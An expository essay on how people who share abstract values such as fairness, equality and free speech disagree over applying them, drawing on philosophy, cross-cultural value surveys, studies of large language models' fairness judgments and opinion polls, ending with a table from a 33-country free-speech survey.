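# Shared Moral Values and Disagreement over How to Apply Them

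## What it means to share a value but apply it differently

People in most cultures say they value fairness, care and honesty, but they disagree, sometimes bitterly, about what those values require in a particular case. An abstract value is a general ideal stated without a situation, and its application is a judgment about what that ideal requires of someone in a specific situation. Psychologists, economists, philosophers and lawyers have all studied the gap between the two. The gap also matters for artificial intelligence, because telling an AI system to be fair is easy and almost nobody will object, but the system then has to act in particular cases, where people may disagree about what is fair.

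Suppose two workers, A and B, share a $120 bonus. A made 90 units, B made 30, and B supports a sick parent. An equal split gives each worker $60. A split in proportion to output gives A $90 and B $30. A split according to need would favor B, perhaps with $80 to A's $40. Those last figures are a guess, because need isn't already measured in numbers the way output is. Someone first has to decide how much supporting a sick parent costs and how much of that cost the employer should take into account.

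Researchers on workplace decisions call these rules equality, equity and need. *Justice and Guanxi in Hiring*, a study of how American and Chinese students react to hiring decisions, takes the three rules from Leventhal's 1976 work. In this research, equity means shares in proportion to contribution. In current political speech, it often means correcting for disadvantage, which would shift the money in the opposite direction in the bonus case. Readers who know the word from the news can therefore easily take a finding to mean its opposite.

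Each split has defenders who sincerely think it is fair. Defenders of $60 each say that the two work side by side and that a bonus is meant to thank the team. Defenders of $90 for A and $30 for B say that A did most of the work and would have reason to feel cheated by much less. Defenders of $40 for A and $80 for B think colleagues who can spare the money should help someone through a bad year. All of them would reject $110 for A and $10 for B, which overpays A even by the equity rule, and all would object if the manager divided the money by eye color. Each holds a different conception of fairness, meaning a worked-out account of what the shared value consists in. The judgments common to all these conceptions form a shared core. Here the core rules out the extremes but leaves A's share unsettled within a $50 range, from $40 to $90.

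Real respondents divide along similar lines. Murphy-Berman and Berman (2002), in *Cross-cultural differences in perceptions of distributive justice*, had people in Hong Kong and Indonesia rate an imaginary allocator who gave out or cut resources according to either merit or need. The Hong Kong respondents rated merit as fairer, and the Indonesian respondents rated need as fairer. But the Hong Kong respondents also thought the allocator who went by merit was less nice, more selfish and less concerned for other people's welfare. Both groups saw giving to the needy as kind, but they disagreed about whether it was also fair.

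### Five sources of disagreement

Two people who both care about fairness can end up at odds over the bonus for at least five reasons:

1. They hold different conceptions of the value. One thinks fairness is equal shares, the other thinks it is pay for output.
2. They give different weights to values that conflict. Both think $90 and $30 is the fair split, but one would give up some fairness out of kindness to B.
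3. They differ over whose claim counts more. B is the manager's cousin, and one of them thinks a manager owes relatives something extra.
4. They believe different things about the facts. One has heard that B's machine was broken for half the week.
5. They mean different things by a word. Both want $90 and $30, and they quarrel anyway, because one calls it "equity" and the other takes that word to mean help for the disadvantaged.

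These disagreements are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. A maintenance log settles whether B's machine was broken. The quarrel over "equity" ends once both people say in dollars what they want. Good translation can do the same between languages, although linguists argue about whether English "fairness" has an exact counterpart elsewhere. Neither facts nor clearer wording resolves disagreements over conceptions, weights or whose claim counts. The person who thinks fairness means equal shares already knows that A made 90 units and still holds that view.

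The sources are hard to tell apart in practice. In *Do Values Conflict?*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argues against the familiar view that equality and freedom are both desirable but that we can have one only by sacrificing the other. The bonus raises a similar doubt about whether two values conflict. A manager who pays $75 and $45 may think $90 and $30 is fair and be adding some kindness, or she may think that fairness itself takes account of the sick parent. Another manager might pay $65 and $55, exactly halfway between the equity split and the need split, but someone who saw only the payslips would probably take that for a slightly careless attempt at equality. Researchers who record only the division in an experiment have the same problem.

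Researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Hassan and Ahmed (2019), in *Fairness in Allocation Decisions*, gave participants in Malaysia short scenarios in which an allocator had money or a favor to give and the candidates were a needy employee and a meritorious one, one of whom was the allocator's relative. The scenarios stated who was needy and who had earned the reward, so the family tie added a claim based on neither need nor output. The researchers could then ask which rule participants expected the allocator to follow and how fair they found it.

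### Concepts, conceptions and endless disputes

Philosophers say that A's and B's defenders share a concept but hold different conceptions of it. John Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, took this distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Rawls wrote that people with rival conceptions of justice can still agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. They can agree because "arbitrary" and "proper" mean little until each person supplies principles for deciding which differences between people are relevant. Rawls himself said that the distinction between concept and conception "settles no important questions." A's and B's defenders can both accept his formula and still disagree about whether B's sick parent is a relevant difference or whether paying B more on that account would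 be arbitrary.

Rawls went on to defend one conception of justice, on which everyone has equal basic rights and inequalities are unjust unless they benefit everyone, and in particular the worst off. He argued that people would choose these principles if they had to decide without knowing their own talents or place in society. He was writing about a society's basic institutions, not bonuses, but his example shows that someone can grant that everybody shares the concept and still argue that some conceptions are better than others.

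Dworkin gave the shared concept more content than Rawls did. In a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books on how judges should read the US Constitution, he imagined telling his children not to treat others unfairly. He held that a group has a concept of unfairness when its members agree on a great many standard cases and use them as benchmarks for disputed ones. A boss who keeps all $120 would presumably be a standard case. The members' conceptions are their rival theories of why the standard cases are unfair.

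The father in Dworkin's example has particular cases in mind when he tells his children to be fair, but he would not accept that he meant only those. If one of them later convinced him that an act he had thought fair was unfair, he would say that his instruction had covered it all along. He has appealed to the concept of fairness, whereas telling them to decide hard cases by Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism would have laid down a particular conception of it. Dworkin insisted that "be fair" is a different kind of instruction from a rule, rather than an incomplete rule. It still constrains the children, since they can try to be fair and fail. He read the constitutional ban on "cruel and unusual punishment" the same way. Capital punishment was standard when the ban came into force, but Dworkin thought this could not settle whether it is cruel, because the text requires judges to work out what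 cruelty is.

All this assumes that one conception really is superior to another, and that argument might reveal which. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, was less hopeful that argument could settle the matter. He held that some concepts inevitably involve endless disputes about their proper use, and that the people disputing need not be confused or disguising their own interests. He illustrates this with a championship in a game something like skittles, which has no points, no judges and no final. Each team has its own style, with one bowling for speed, another for direction, and others for height or spin. The champion is the team that plays the game best, and each team's supporters believe that theirs does.

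Gallie defined such concepts by five conditions. The concept must express approval of some achievement. The achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently without absurdity. The achievement must also be open to unpredictable change. Each side must know that others contest its use of the concept, and must have some appreciation of their criteria. He then raised the objection that the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers may just be doing two different things under one name. Their dispute would then be about a word, and would end if somebody pointed this out. To answer this objection, he added two conditions. The rival uses must descend from an exemplar whose authority all sides accept, such as an admired early team, and it must be plausible that competition among them sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement.

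Social justice was one of Gallie's real examples, along with art, democracy and the Christian life, and he thought it unusual because it had only two descriptions. In one, people receive what they merit, and in the other, people cooperate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life, and everyone who cooperates gets enough for such a life. These descriptions nearly match A's case and B's. Gallie thought that any morality worthy of the name contains both, and he mentioned that adults sometimes encourage children to show their worth and sometimes to pitch in for the family.

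The bonus example fits Gallie's conditions only loosely, as he admitted all his own examples did. He named no exemplar in his short discussion of social justice, and it is hard to think what one would be for splitting a bonus. His definition also requires people to appreciate rival criteria, and many who find $90 and $30 obviously fair seem not to. His more modest claim, that a dispute can go on forever and still rest on "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence," holds up better.

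### Thin and thick terms

How much people agree on when they share a value depends partly on whether the concept is thin or thick, a contrast the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced in 1985. A thin term such as "good" or "wrong" expresses little beyond approval or disapproval, while a thick term also describes the thing being judged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that a selfish act has to involve giving oneself some priority over others, whereas a bad act might be almost anything. Williams held that thick concepts guide action and that their use depends on what the world is like, so people who have learned one can agree on whether it applies to a new situation. Scanlon (2003), in *Thickness and Theory*, attributes the difference to the relative emptiness of thin concepts. "Coward," "betrayal" and "gratitude" get their content from particular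 social worlds, and "right" and "duty" have much less content.

Samuel Scheffler, reviewing Williams's book, put "just" and "fair" among the words that are hard to class as either thick or thin. They are more descriptive than "right" but less descriptive than "cruel" or "tactful." If so, we would expect people who agree on fairness to agree about more cases than people who agree only on goodness, and about fewer than people who agree on cruelty.

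It might seem that the remedy is to use thicker words. But thick words tend to be local. "Chaste" has a point only within a certain kind of sexual morality, and two societies may understand courage so differently that they have two concepts of it. Scanlon adds that content is a virtue only if it is the right content, and that there are plenty of thick concepts, racist ones for instance, that nobody should want to use. A vocabulary rich enough to decide the bonus case would probably be one that A's defenders and B's defenders do not share. (Michael Walzer uses "thin" and "thick" for something related but different, the minimal morality that many societies have in common and the full moralities of particular ones.)

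### One answer from an AI system

A person can conclude that reasonable people differ and leave it there, but an AI system dividing the $120 has to enter two numbers, even though people who share its value want different ones. It can ask the employer which rule to use, which is often sensible when there is someone to ask. It can also present all three splits with the case for each, but then the reader chooses, and the reader is more likely to be the employer than B. If it pays $60 each whenever it has no instructions, it has in effect adopted equality as its conception of fairness, even though an even split may look neutral.

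In Dworkin's terms, a developer who writes "be fair" in a system's instructions appeals to the concept of fairness and leaves the system to apply whatever conception it learned in training. A developer who writes "pay in proportion to output" specifies a conception, and so sides with A before learning about the parent. The central question is whether wide agreement on values like fairness gives a system enough guidance to act, or only postpones disagreements that the system must then settle.

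Researchers have studied how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, apply fairness when people don't tell them which conception of it to use. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that the models' divisions of resources did not match human preferences, and that some models behaved very differently when choosing from a menu of divisions than when proposing their own. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared a broad set of models with people on matched scenarios. The models tended to prefer stricter fairness constraints than people did and showed more self-interest, and their judgments were sensitive to how the researchers framed the information. When a model's answer depends on the form of the question, it is hard to say that the model has a settled conception of fairness.

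Han and colleagues also note that when goods cannot be divided, no single definition of fairness can always be satisfied, however an allocator is trained. For example, a division is envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. If the bonus were one concert ticket that both workers wanted, whoever went without it would prefer the other's share, so no division would be envy-free. The $120 can be divided, so all three rules give workable answers and the only difficulty is choosing among them.

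### What "culture" means in these studies

Much of the evidence on shared values compares cultures, and most of these studies treat a sample of people from one country as a culture. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, quote researchers who used managers' passports to identify their cultural background. Taras and colleagues argue that this makes sense only if people within a country have similar values and people in different countries have different ones. National borders often have little to do with shared values. British administrators, for example, created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two colonies for convenience. Taras and colleagues pooled 558 studies that used Geert Hofstede's framework for measuring cultural values and found that about 80 percent of the variation in values lay within countries.

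Other studies attribute even less of the variation in values to country. *A New Way to Look at the Data* cites findings that values and personality traits vary 9 to 15 times as much within countries as between them. In *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, a 2023 study of 67 countries, differences between countries accounted for between 4.4 percent of the variation (in how widely people extend their moral concern) and 12.3 percent (in how central being moral is to their sense of themselves). The researchers suspect that their survey method somewhat inflated the share attributed to individuals. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three international data sets, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values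 matter most. Only conformity values followed the pattern expected if each country had its own shared culture. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* found that the concrete examples people give of a value also differ more within countries than between them in most cases.

Readers can also make too much of these percentages. Imagine two countries of equal size, where 72 percent of people in one and 28 percent in the other prefer the equity split for the bonus. Only about a fifth of the variation in answers lies between the countries, yet they would vote for opposite rules. If the figures were 60 and 40 percent, the share between countries would fall to 4 percent and the majorities would still be opposed. So the averages from Hong Kong and Indonesia may predict fairly well which rule would win a vote in each place, but predict poorly what an individual there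 thinks. In the 60–40 case, an AI system that guessed each user's idea of fairness from their country would be wrong about four users in ten.

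## Surveys of abstract values and tests of how people apply them

Most of the evidence that people in different countries share the same values comes from questionnaires. Researchers give people a list of values, such as honesty, equality and wealth, and ask how much each one matters to them. The most widely used list comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who defines values as desirable goals that vary in importance and guide people across many situations. He reasoned that people everywhere have bodily needs, must coordinate with one another and depend on groups that must survive, and he derived ten types of value from these requirements.

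In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) used this list to look for similarities between nations. The table gives the ten types, a few of the survey items that measure each, and the average ratings from the 13 nations where their samples were most representative.

| Value type | Goal | Some of the items | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one meets often | Helpful, honest, loyal | 4.72 |
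| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Freedom, creativity | 4.42 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice | 4.42 |
| Security | Safety and stability | Family security, social order | 4.38 |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Politeness, obedience | 4.19 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Ambitious, capable | 3.85 |
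| Hedonism | Pleasure | Enjoying life | 3.73 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Daring, a varied life | 3.08 |
| Tradition | Respect for custom and religion | Devout, humble | 2.85 |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority | 2.35 |

Universalism here means Schwartz's value of concern for all people and nature. Other researchers use the word for a preference for rules over relationships, or for giving equally to insiders and strangers. The items closest to fairness, which is not on Schwartz's list by name, are equality and social justice, and both count toward universalism. Honesty and loyalty both count toward benevolence, so two people can give benevolence the same score and still disagree about whether to lie for a friend.

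Schwartz arranges the ten types of values in a circle. Neighbors, such as power and achievement, have compatible goals, and types on opposite sides tend to conflict. Self-direction lies across from conformity, for example, since it's hard to act independently and also do what everyone expects. Studies in dozens of countries have found roughly this pattern, even where people differ widely in which values they put first.

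Respondents rate 56 or 57 single values, each with a short explanation, as guiding principles in their own lives. The scale runs from -1 (opposed to the respondent's principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). It has more positive than negative points because people view most values favorably and differ mainly in how favorably. The researchers average the ratings of the values that belong to each type.

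### A ranking that most samples share

Schwartz and Bardi compared three sets of samples: representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations, and about 19,000 college students in 54 nations. In all three, benevolence ranked first on average, followed by self-direction and universalism, and power ranked last. The middle of the ranking varied a little. For instance, students put achievement fourth, while teachers put it sixth.

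An average can hide a lot of disagreement, so the researchers also correlated each national sample's ratings with the average of the other samples in its set. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means no relation. The correlation was at least .80 for 83 percent of the samples. The lowest in the 13-nation set was Chile's, at .80.

The exceptions include the Black African samples, in all of which people rated conformity above every other type and gave unusually little importance to self-direction. These samples correlated highly with one another, averaging .92 among teachers and .94 among students, so they seem to share an alternative ranking. Students in Fiji and the Philippines also put conformity first. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the large households in which the African respondents grew up, averaging more than ten people, depend on obedience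 to shared rules and leave children little privacy in which to develop independence. But household size presumably can't explain why teachers in France and Switzerland also fell below .80.

The samples also deserve some caution. In the 13-nation set, the Chinese sample was factory workers in Shanghai, and the only African sample was employed White South Africans in one area, who matched the average more closely than any other sample, at .97. Looking only at the most representative samples would therefore miss the largest exception in the data.

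Schwartz and Bardi tentatively suggest that the common ranking reflects what groups need in order to function. Families and other close groups would fall apart without cooperation, so parents teach benevolence early. Self-direction motivates people to work and solve problems without setting them against each other, while the pursuit of power often harms others. If this is right, every society needs some way of getting along, but many ways might work, and people could agree on the ranking while living by quite different arrangements.

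### How a high correlation leaves room for disagreement

Suppose two towns rate five values. The first town gives kindness 5, fairness 4, success 3, pleasure 2 and power 1. The second town swaps the ratings for kindness and fairness but keeps the rest the same. The two sets of ratings correlate at .90, the same as the median correlation Schwartz and Bardi found for teachers.

Suppose each town has to divide the $120 bonus, and people in both think that the fair split is $90 for A and $30 for B and that kindness would mean giving B more. The first town puts kindness first and raises B's share, while the second puts fairness first and leaves it at $30. The towns disagree whenever kindness and fairness conflict, but the correlation between their values stays high because they agree about pleasure and power, which are irrelevant to the bonus.

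Identical rankings wouldn't guarantee agreement either. If both towns ranked all the values the same way, with fairness first, the correlation would be 1, but they could still disagree about whether fairness means $60 each.

Real samples show the first kind of gap. The values of teachers in Singapore correlated .89 with those of the other teacher samples, but the Singaporean teachers rated security highest and self-direction only fifth. American students' values also correlated .89 with those of the other student samples, but the Americans put achievement second, hedonism third and Schwartz's universalism seventh. Schwartz and Bardi, who did most to establish the common ranking, stress that these differences are important. They describe the average Singaporean teacher as holding very conservative values, and infer that the American students care much less about strangers than is typical elsewhere.

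### What the ratings leave out

The survey gives respondents no situation to think about. Schwartz and Bardi acknowledge that rating abstract values out of context on a complicated scale does not suit some of the world's population, and they found signs of unreliable answers in six of their 123 samples. The survey also does not force respondents to choose between values, so they can rate honesty and loyalty equally high without saying which should take priority when a friend asks for a false alibi.

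People may also rate values highly without having thought much about them. The psychologist Gregory Maio and a colleague have argued that values are truisms, meaning that people accept them readily but seldom examine or discuss them. Their argument, as *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* presents it, is that people who never discuss a value have little chance to reach a common understanding of it. Two respondents can both give equality a 7 and have different things in mind, or nothing very definite.

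A more technical dispute concerns how researchers adjust the scores. Some groups give every value higher ratings than other groups do, so Schwartz and Bardi shifted each sample's ratings to center them around 4. Imagine a survey with only two values. People in one country rate benevolence 6 and power 4, and people in another rate them 5 and 3. After centering, both countries have 5 and 3. This correction is sensible if the first group just tends to use higher numbers, but it erases a real difference if its members care more about both values.

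Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, report convincing evidence that a person's average rating reflects more than a habit of marking items high or low. They still accept Schwartz's defense of centering, that behavior depends on the balance between opposing values, so researchers need to know the values' relative importance. That seems right for conflicts between values. Focusing on relative importance also means that the common ranking is evidence about which values people put ahead of others, and much weaker evidence about how strongly they hold any of them.

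Witte and colleagues instead object to treating a country's average as its values. Suppose half the people in a country rate self-direction 6 and conformity 2, and the other half do the reverse. The country averages 4 on both, though nobody there rated either value 4. They propose sorting individuals by the pattern of their priorities and comparing how common each pattern is in each country. An AI system built to follow a country's average priorities could similarly end up with a compromise that neither half wanted.

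Schwartz's survey also existed in 39 language versions, which may not match exactly, so answers may be hard to compare. To check that items meant nearly the same thing everywhere, he and his colleagues looked at how the items related to one another within each culture. They left the 11 items that failed this test, including self-respect and true friendship, out of the scores. Such a check can show that people who prize equality also tend to prize social justice in each country, but not that people in different countries would treat the same people equally.

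Schwartz and Bardi address the objection that people may only claim to hold the values they endorse. They reply that ratings on the same survey are related to what people do or intend to do, including how they vote, which medical specialty they choose, what they buy and whether they cooperate. The evidence comes from 19 countries or territories, including Brazil and Hong Kong. Studies in Finland and Israel also found that people who like to present themselves favorably were no more likely than others to report that values mattered to them.

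This is a good answer to the charge that people only pay lip service to values, although values don't strongly affect behavior. It doesn't settle whether people apply values in the same way. Hanel's doctoral thesis, *Human values and value instantiations* (2016), which Maio supervised, describes a list of value-expressing behaviors that researchers developed in Israel. When other researchers used the list in Canada, values predicted those behaviors somewhat less well. Hanel suggests that the behaviors may have been less typical expressions of the values for Canadians, but notes that other differences between the samples could be responsible.

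### From a value to an example of it

Maio describes values as existing in the mind at three levels. The first level is the system of values, as in Schwartz's circle, where some values support each other and some conflict. The second is single abstract values, such as equality, each with the importance a person gives it. The third is instantiations, the concrete behaviors and situations that a person treats as examples of a value. Schwartz's survey measures the second level and helps to map the first. The quarrel over whether $60 each is a fair bonus is about instantiations, the third level.

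Some examples of a value are more typical than others. In Britain, treating men and women alike is a typical example of equality, while treating left-handed people like everyone else is an unusual one. In experiments by Maio and colleagues, people who thought about a typical example of equality later behaved more equally than people who thought about an unusual one. The researchers found no evidence that thinking about the typical example made equality more important to participants. It seems to have made them quicker to notice when equality applied to a later situation.

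People may fail to apply a value because they don't notice that it is relevant. In an experiment by John Darley and Daniel Batson, theology students in a hurry were less likely to help a person lying beside their path than students with time to spare. Maio suggests that the hurried students may have seen the situation as a matter of punctuality or politeness, and so failed to see that helpfulness was relevant. They could still have rated helpfulness very highly on a questionnaire.

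If abstract values are so similar across countries, cultural differences may lie in the examples people give of them. Hanel, Maio and colleagues tested this idea in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*. In their first study, 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom each wrote about four of 23 values. They described situations in which each value mattered, who was involved and what those people did.

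Some answers reflected local life. Indian participants mentioned caste in connection with equality, and Brazilians mentioned electric fences in connection with family security and competitive entrance exams in connection with success. But large national differences were rare, and only two examples were at least 50 percentage points more common in one country than another. Sixty-two percent of Brazilians and 3 percent of Indians gave putting rubbish in a bin as an example of protecting the environment, and 57 percent of Britons and 6 percent of Indians gave art as an example of creativity.

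People within each country gave very different examples. For most of the 23 values, no single example came to mind for half the participants in any country, and in India this was true of all 23. This is some evidence against the idea that each culture has its own shared understanding of a value. The variation also made national differences hard to detect, because only about 30 to 40 people per country wrote about each value and the 50-point threshold would miss moderate differences. The Indian participants wrote in English, which was not the first language of most of them, and the researchers struggled to interpret some of their answers.

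The second study reversed the task and left out India. In it, 677 students in Brazil and the United Kingdom read concrete examples and chose which of six values each one promoted. The researchers counted an example as correctly matched only if participants chose the intended value significantly more often than any other answer. Brazilians correctly matched 94 of 138 examples and Britons 110 of 137. Participants often recognized the value promoted by examples that people in their own country rarely thought of. For instance, Britons seldom thought of saving water when asked about protecting the environment, but they readily recognized the connection.

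Only five examples produced differences of 50 points or more. In one, 83 percent of Britons chose freedom for "living your own life and not following the crowd," while 84 percent of Brazilians chose self-discipline. In another, most Britons connected customer service with helpfulness, while most Brazilians connected it with social justice, perhaps because corruption is a prominent issue in Brazil.

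These two studies only partly support the idea that agreement on abstract values conceals cultural disagreement about their application. People in different places think of different examples of a value, but they mostly recognize each other's examples. Still, participants in the matching task had to say only which value an act belongs to, which is easier than applying the value. Someone can recognize pay for output as one idea of fairness and still insist that this bonus be split equally, at $60 each. A Brazilian and a Briton who both connect saving water with the environment may disagree about whether to ration it during a drought.

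### Equality in Turkey

Hanel's thesis contains a clearer case of the same value leading to different judgments. He used the fourth round of the European Social Survey, which covered more than 56,700 people in 31 countries, including 2,416 in Turkey. Respondents rated how important it is that people are treated equally and have equal opportunities, from 1 (strongest endorsement) to 6 (weakest). The averages were nearly the same, at 2.06 in Turkey and 2.10 in the other countries.

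Two other items measured agreement that a woman should be prepared to cut down on paid work for the sake of her family, and that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. On these items, 1 meant strong agreement and 5 strong disagreement. Turkish respondents averaged 2.14 on the first, compared with 2.86 elsewhere, and 2.20 on the second, compared with 3.61 elsewhere. Measured in standard deviations, the gap on scarce jobs was about 25 times the gap on equality.

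Hanel also checked whether people who cared more about equality were more opposed to these statements. In the other countries they were, but only very slightly. In Turkey, people who cared more about equality were slightly more likely to accept the unequal treatment of women, with correlations of .11 and .13. These correlations are weak evidence, because they account for less than 2 percent of the variation in answers and could come from a few respondents who tend to agree with whatever they read. The difference in averages is much stronger evidence.

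It is less clear what kind of disagreement this is, because the survey didn't ask for reasons. Hanel suggests that some people may apply equality among men and among women but not between the two, or may think that equal treatment takes account of different needs, abilities and duties. These people would have a different conception of equality. But a respondent might instead agree that favoring men is unequal and think that a family's income matters more than equality when work is scarce. That would be a difference in how much weight people give each value. People in Turkey and elsewhere would support an instruction to treat people equally to almost the same degree, but they would have very different expectations of an AI system asked to help choose between a man and a woman for a scarce job.

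### The belief that an act serves a value

People also need to believe that an act serves a value before the value can motivate them to do it. Someone who cares about nature will like electric cars if she believes they are better for the environment than the alternatives, and dislike them if she believes they are worse. Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues (2019) call these value-instantiating beliefs in *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation*, and argue that valuing personal security can lead most people to favor vaccination but lead those who think vaccines are dangerous to oppose it.

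They tested the idea in an online experiment with 1,724 participants and three trials. Participants read short descriptions of a choice, and the researchers varied whether the description was neutral or presented the behavior as serving a value or working against it. They then measured what participants believed and felt about the behavior and whether they intended to do it. In all three trials, these beliefs strongly affected how well personal values predicted attitudes and intentions. They also determined the direction of the relationship, so caring more about a value could make people like the behavior more or less, depending on whether they thought it served the value.

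Even a perfect values survey would therefore have limits. It could measure exactly how much a person cared about security, but a system using it would still need information about what she thought was dangerous. The experiment measured hypothetical choices and stated intentions, so it is better evidence about how people form judgments than about what they later do.

### Questionnaires against concrete situations

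The most direct comparison of people's value priorities in the abstract and in specific situations comes from Re3Culture, a dataset built for AI developers. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each person filled in a 21-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten values. Participants then chose practical questions on topics such as family, work and law. For each question, they picked the relevant values, ranked them, and wrote an answer guided by that ranking. They did this once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expected.

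The researchers tested whether the questionnaire predicted people's rankings. Suppose a woman's questionnaire puts security above benevolence, but when asked about the care of an elderly parent, she ranks benevolence first and security second. The questionnaire's prediction for that pair is wrong. Across all such pairs, people's own questionnaires predicted the right order about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Questionnaires from people with very different values predicted the order less accurately, so the abstract answers contain some information about the person, but very little about which of two relevant values that person will put first in a given case.

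Priorities also shifted with the topic. On questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity received about 20 percent of the total weight that participants gave to values, and self-direction about 15 percent. On questions about personal life choices, self-direction received 36 percent and conformity less than 12. A person can reasonably think both that everyone should obey the same traffic laws and that nobody else should choose her career, but a single ranking of values can't represent both opinions.

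The 53 percent figure probably understates the connection between abstract and situated values. Participants described values in their own terms or picked them from a list made for each question, and the researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4, to assign each description to exactly one of Schwartz's ten types. But some descriptions might reasonably fit several types. Caring for one's parents, for example, could go under benevolence, conformity or tradition. Random mistakes in this step would push the result toward 50 percent. The test was also hard because it compared only values the participant had already selected as relevant. A questionnaire might be more useful for predicting which values someone would consider at all.

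The results also depend on how the questions were chosen. Yao and colleagues used language models to remove questions with factual answers and keep those on which simulated respondents from different cultures set different priorities. Participants then answered only questions that they considered realistic, important to their culture and distinctive of it. People are especially likely to disagree on such questions, so the results might differ for routine decisions. The researchers sought participants of varied ages, regions and ethnic groups but did not claim that their samples matched national populations exactly.

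Even a correct ranking of someone's values was often not enough to work out their answer. Yao and colleagues had a language model judge whether each written answer fit the values its author had ranked, and it judged that 95 percent did. When they swapped the top two values and left the answer unchanged, the model judged that 84.5 percent still fit. People can also reach the same answer from different values. One participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, the first out of concern for accuracy and the second out of concern for public safety and social order.

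The researchers conclude that developers should ask people directly which values they put first in concrete situations, partly because people's preferences between chatbot answers were a poor guide to their values. Rankings collected this way partly carried over to new situations. They were most similar among people from the same culture answering questions on the same topic, and differed more across topics, even within one culture. A system that had learned how Singaporeans weigh duties to their parents would have a reasonable starting point for another question about family in Singapore, but a much poorer one for a question about the law.

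## Polls on free speech: support for the principle and for its applications

Polls on free speech are a useful test of whether people who endorse a value also accept its applications, because pollsters have asked about both since the 1930s. In 1938, 96 percent of people polled by the American company Gallup said they believed in freedom of speech. But only 40 percent would let "radicals" hold meetings and express their views, and 36 percent would let communists do so, according to Gallup's *Tolerance of Free Speech Had Its Limits*.

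The best-known early study is Prothro and Grigg's *Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (1960). The two political scientists doubted that a democracy needs near-unanimous agreement on its basic principles. They interviewed a random one percent of registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. They first read out five general statements, for example that the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions, and that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with each.

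The researchers then read out ten statements about particular cases. Three were about whether someone should be allowed to give a speech against churches and religion, for government ownership of the railroads and big industries, or for Communism. Others were about whether a Black or Communist candidate should be allowed to run for mayor, and whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on spending taxes. None of the ten drew 90 percent agreement in either city. On six of them, including the speeches against religion and for Communism, voters in both cities were closer to an even split than to unanimity, and most Tallahassee voters opposed allowing the speech for Communism.

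Voters came closer to agreement on the taxpayer question, but most of them rejected the principle. Even among the better educated, 75.8 percent in Ann Arbor and 81.5 percent in Tallahassee wanted to bar people who paid no tax from voting in such a referendum. Prothro and Grigg call this a plain inconsistency, since people who pay no tax are still citizens. They are right if "every citizen" is taken literally, but people who agree with a general statement probably don't read it that strictly.

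The answers people gave interviewers were also a poor guide to their behavior. In Tallahassee, 42 percent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, but a Black candidate had campaigned for the office a few months earlier, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct him.

*Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (McClosky, 1964) used 1950s surveys of several thousand people to compare politically active Americans with the general public. According to the lecture notes *The original democracy scale and its re-application*, both groups overwhelmingly supported abstract principles but gave much less support to specific applications of them. The active group widely accepted the procedural rules of democracy, but support for them stayed below 75 percent among the general public. In a footnote, McClosky suggested that some of this inconsistency may come from democracy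 itself, because nobody can enforce one of its values absolutely without infringing others.

### The same gap in dozens of countries

In 2015, the Pew Research Center surveyed 40,786 people in 38 countries. *Global Support for Principle of Free Expression* (Wike and Simmons 2015) reports that majorities in nearly all of the countries considered free speech at least somewhat important. Pew also asked whether people should be allowed to make five kinds of public statement. In the median country, 80 percent would allow criticism of the government's policies. According to FIRE, an American free-speech organization, the medians were between 25 and 35 percent for statements offensive to minority groups, statements offensive to the respondent's own religion or beliefs, sexually explicit statements and calls for violent protest.

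Lebanon had the widest gap, with 98 percent willing to allow criticism of the government and 1 percent willing to allow offense to minorities or to religion, according to Pew Research Center's *Publics Worldwide Support Right to Criticize Their Government* (2015). Poland was the only country surveyed where a majority would allow calls for violent protest, at 60 percent, compared with 44 percent in the United States and 11 percent in Germany.

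In *Who Cares about Free Speech?*, Skaaning and Krishnarajan (2021) reused several of Pew's questions in 33 countries. The table's first column of figures gives the percentage of respondents who called it important or very important that people can say what they want without government censorship. The next three give the percentages who would allow particular kinds of statement, and the last gives the percentage who would let the media publish sensitive national security information.

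| Country | Free speech is important | Criticize the government | Offend the respondent's religion | Offend minority groups | Publish security information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 98 | 95 | 79 | 64 | 28 |
| United States | 95 | 88 | 78 | 66 | 37 |
| Germany | 97 | 94 | 53 | 34 | 58 |
| India | 89 | 67 | 44 | 40 | 35 |
| Turkey | 95 | 78 | 27 | 27 | 32 |
| Indonesia | 88 | 83 | 26 | 27 | 45 |

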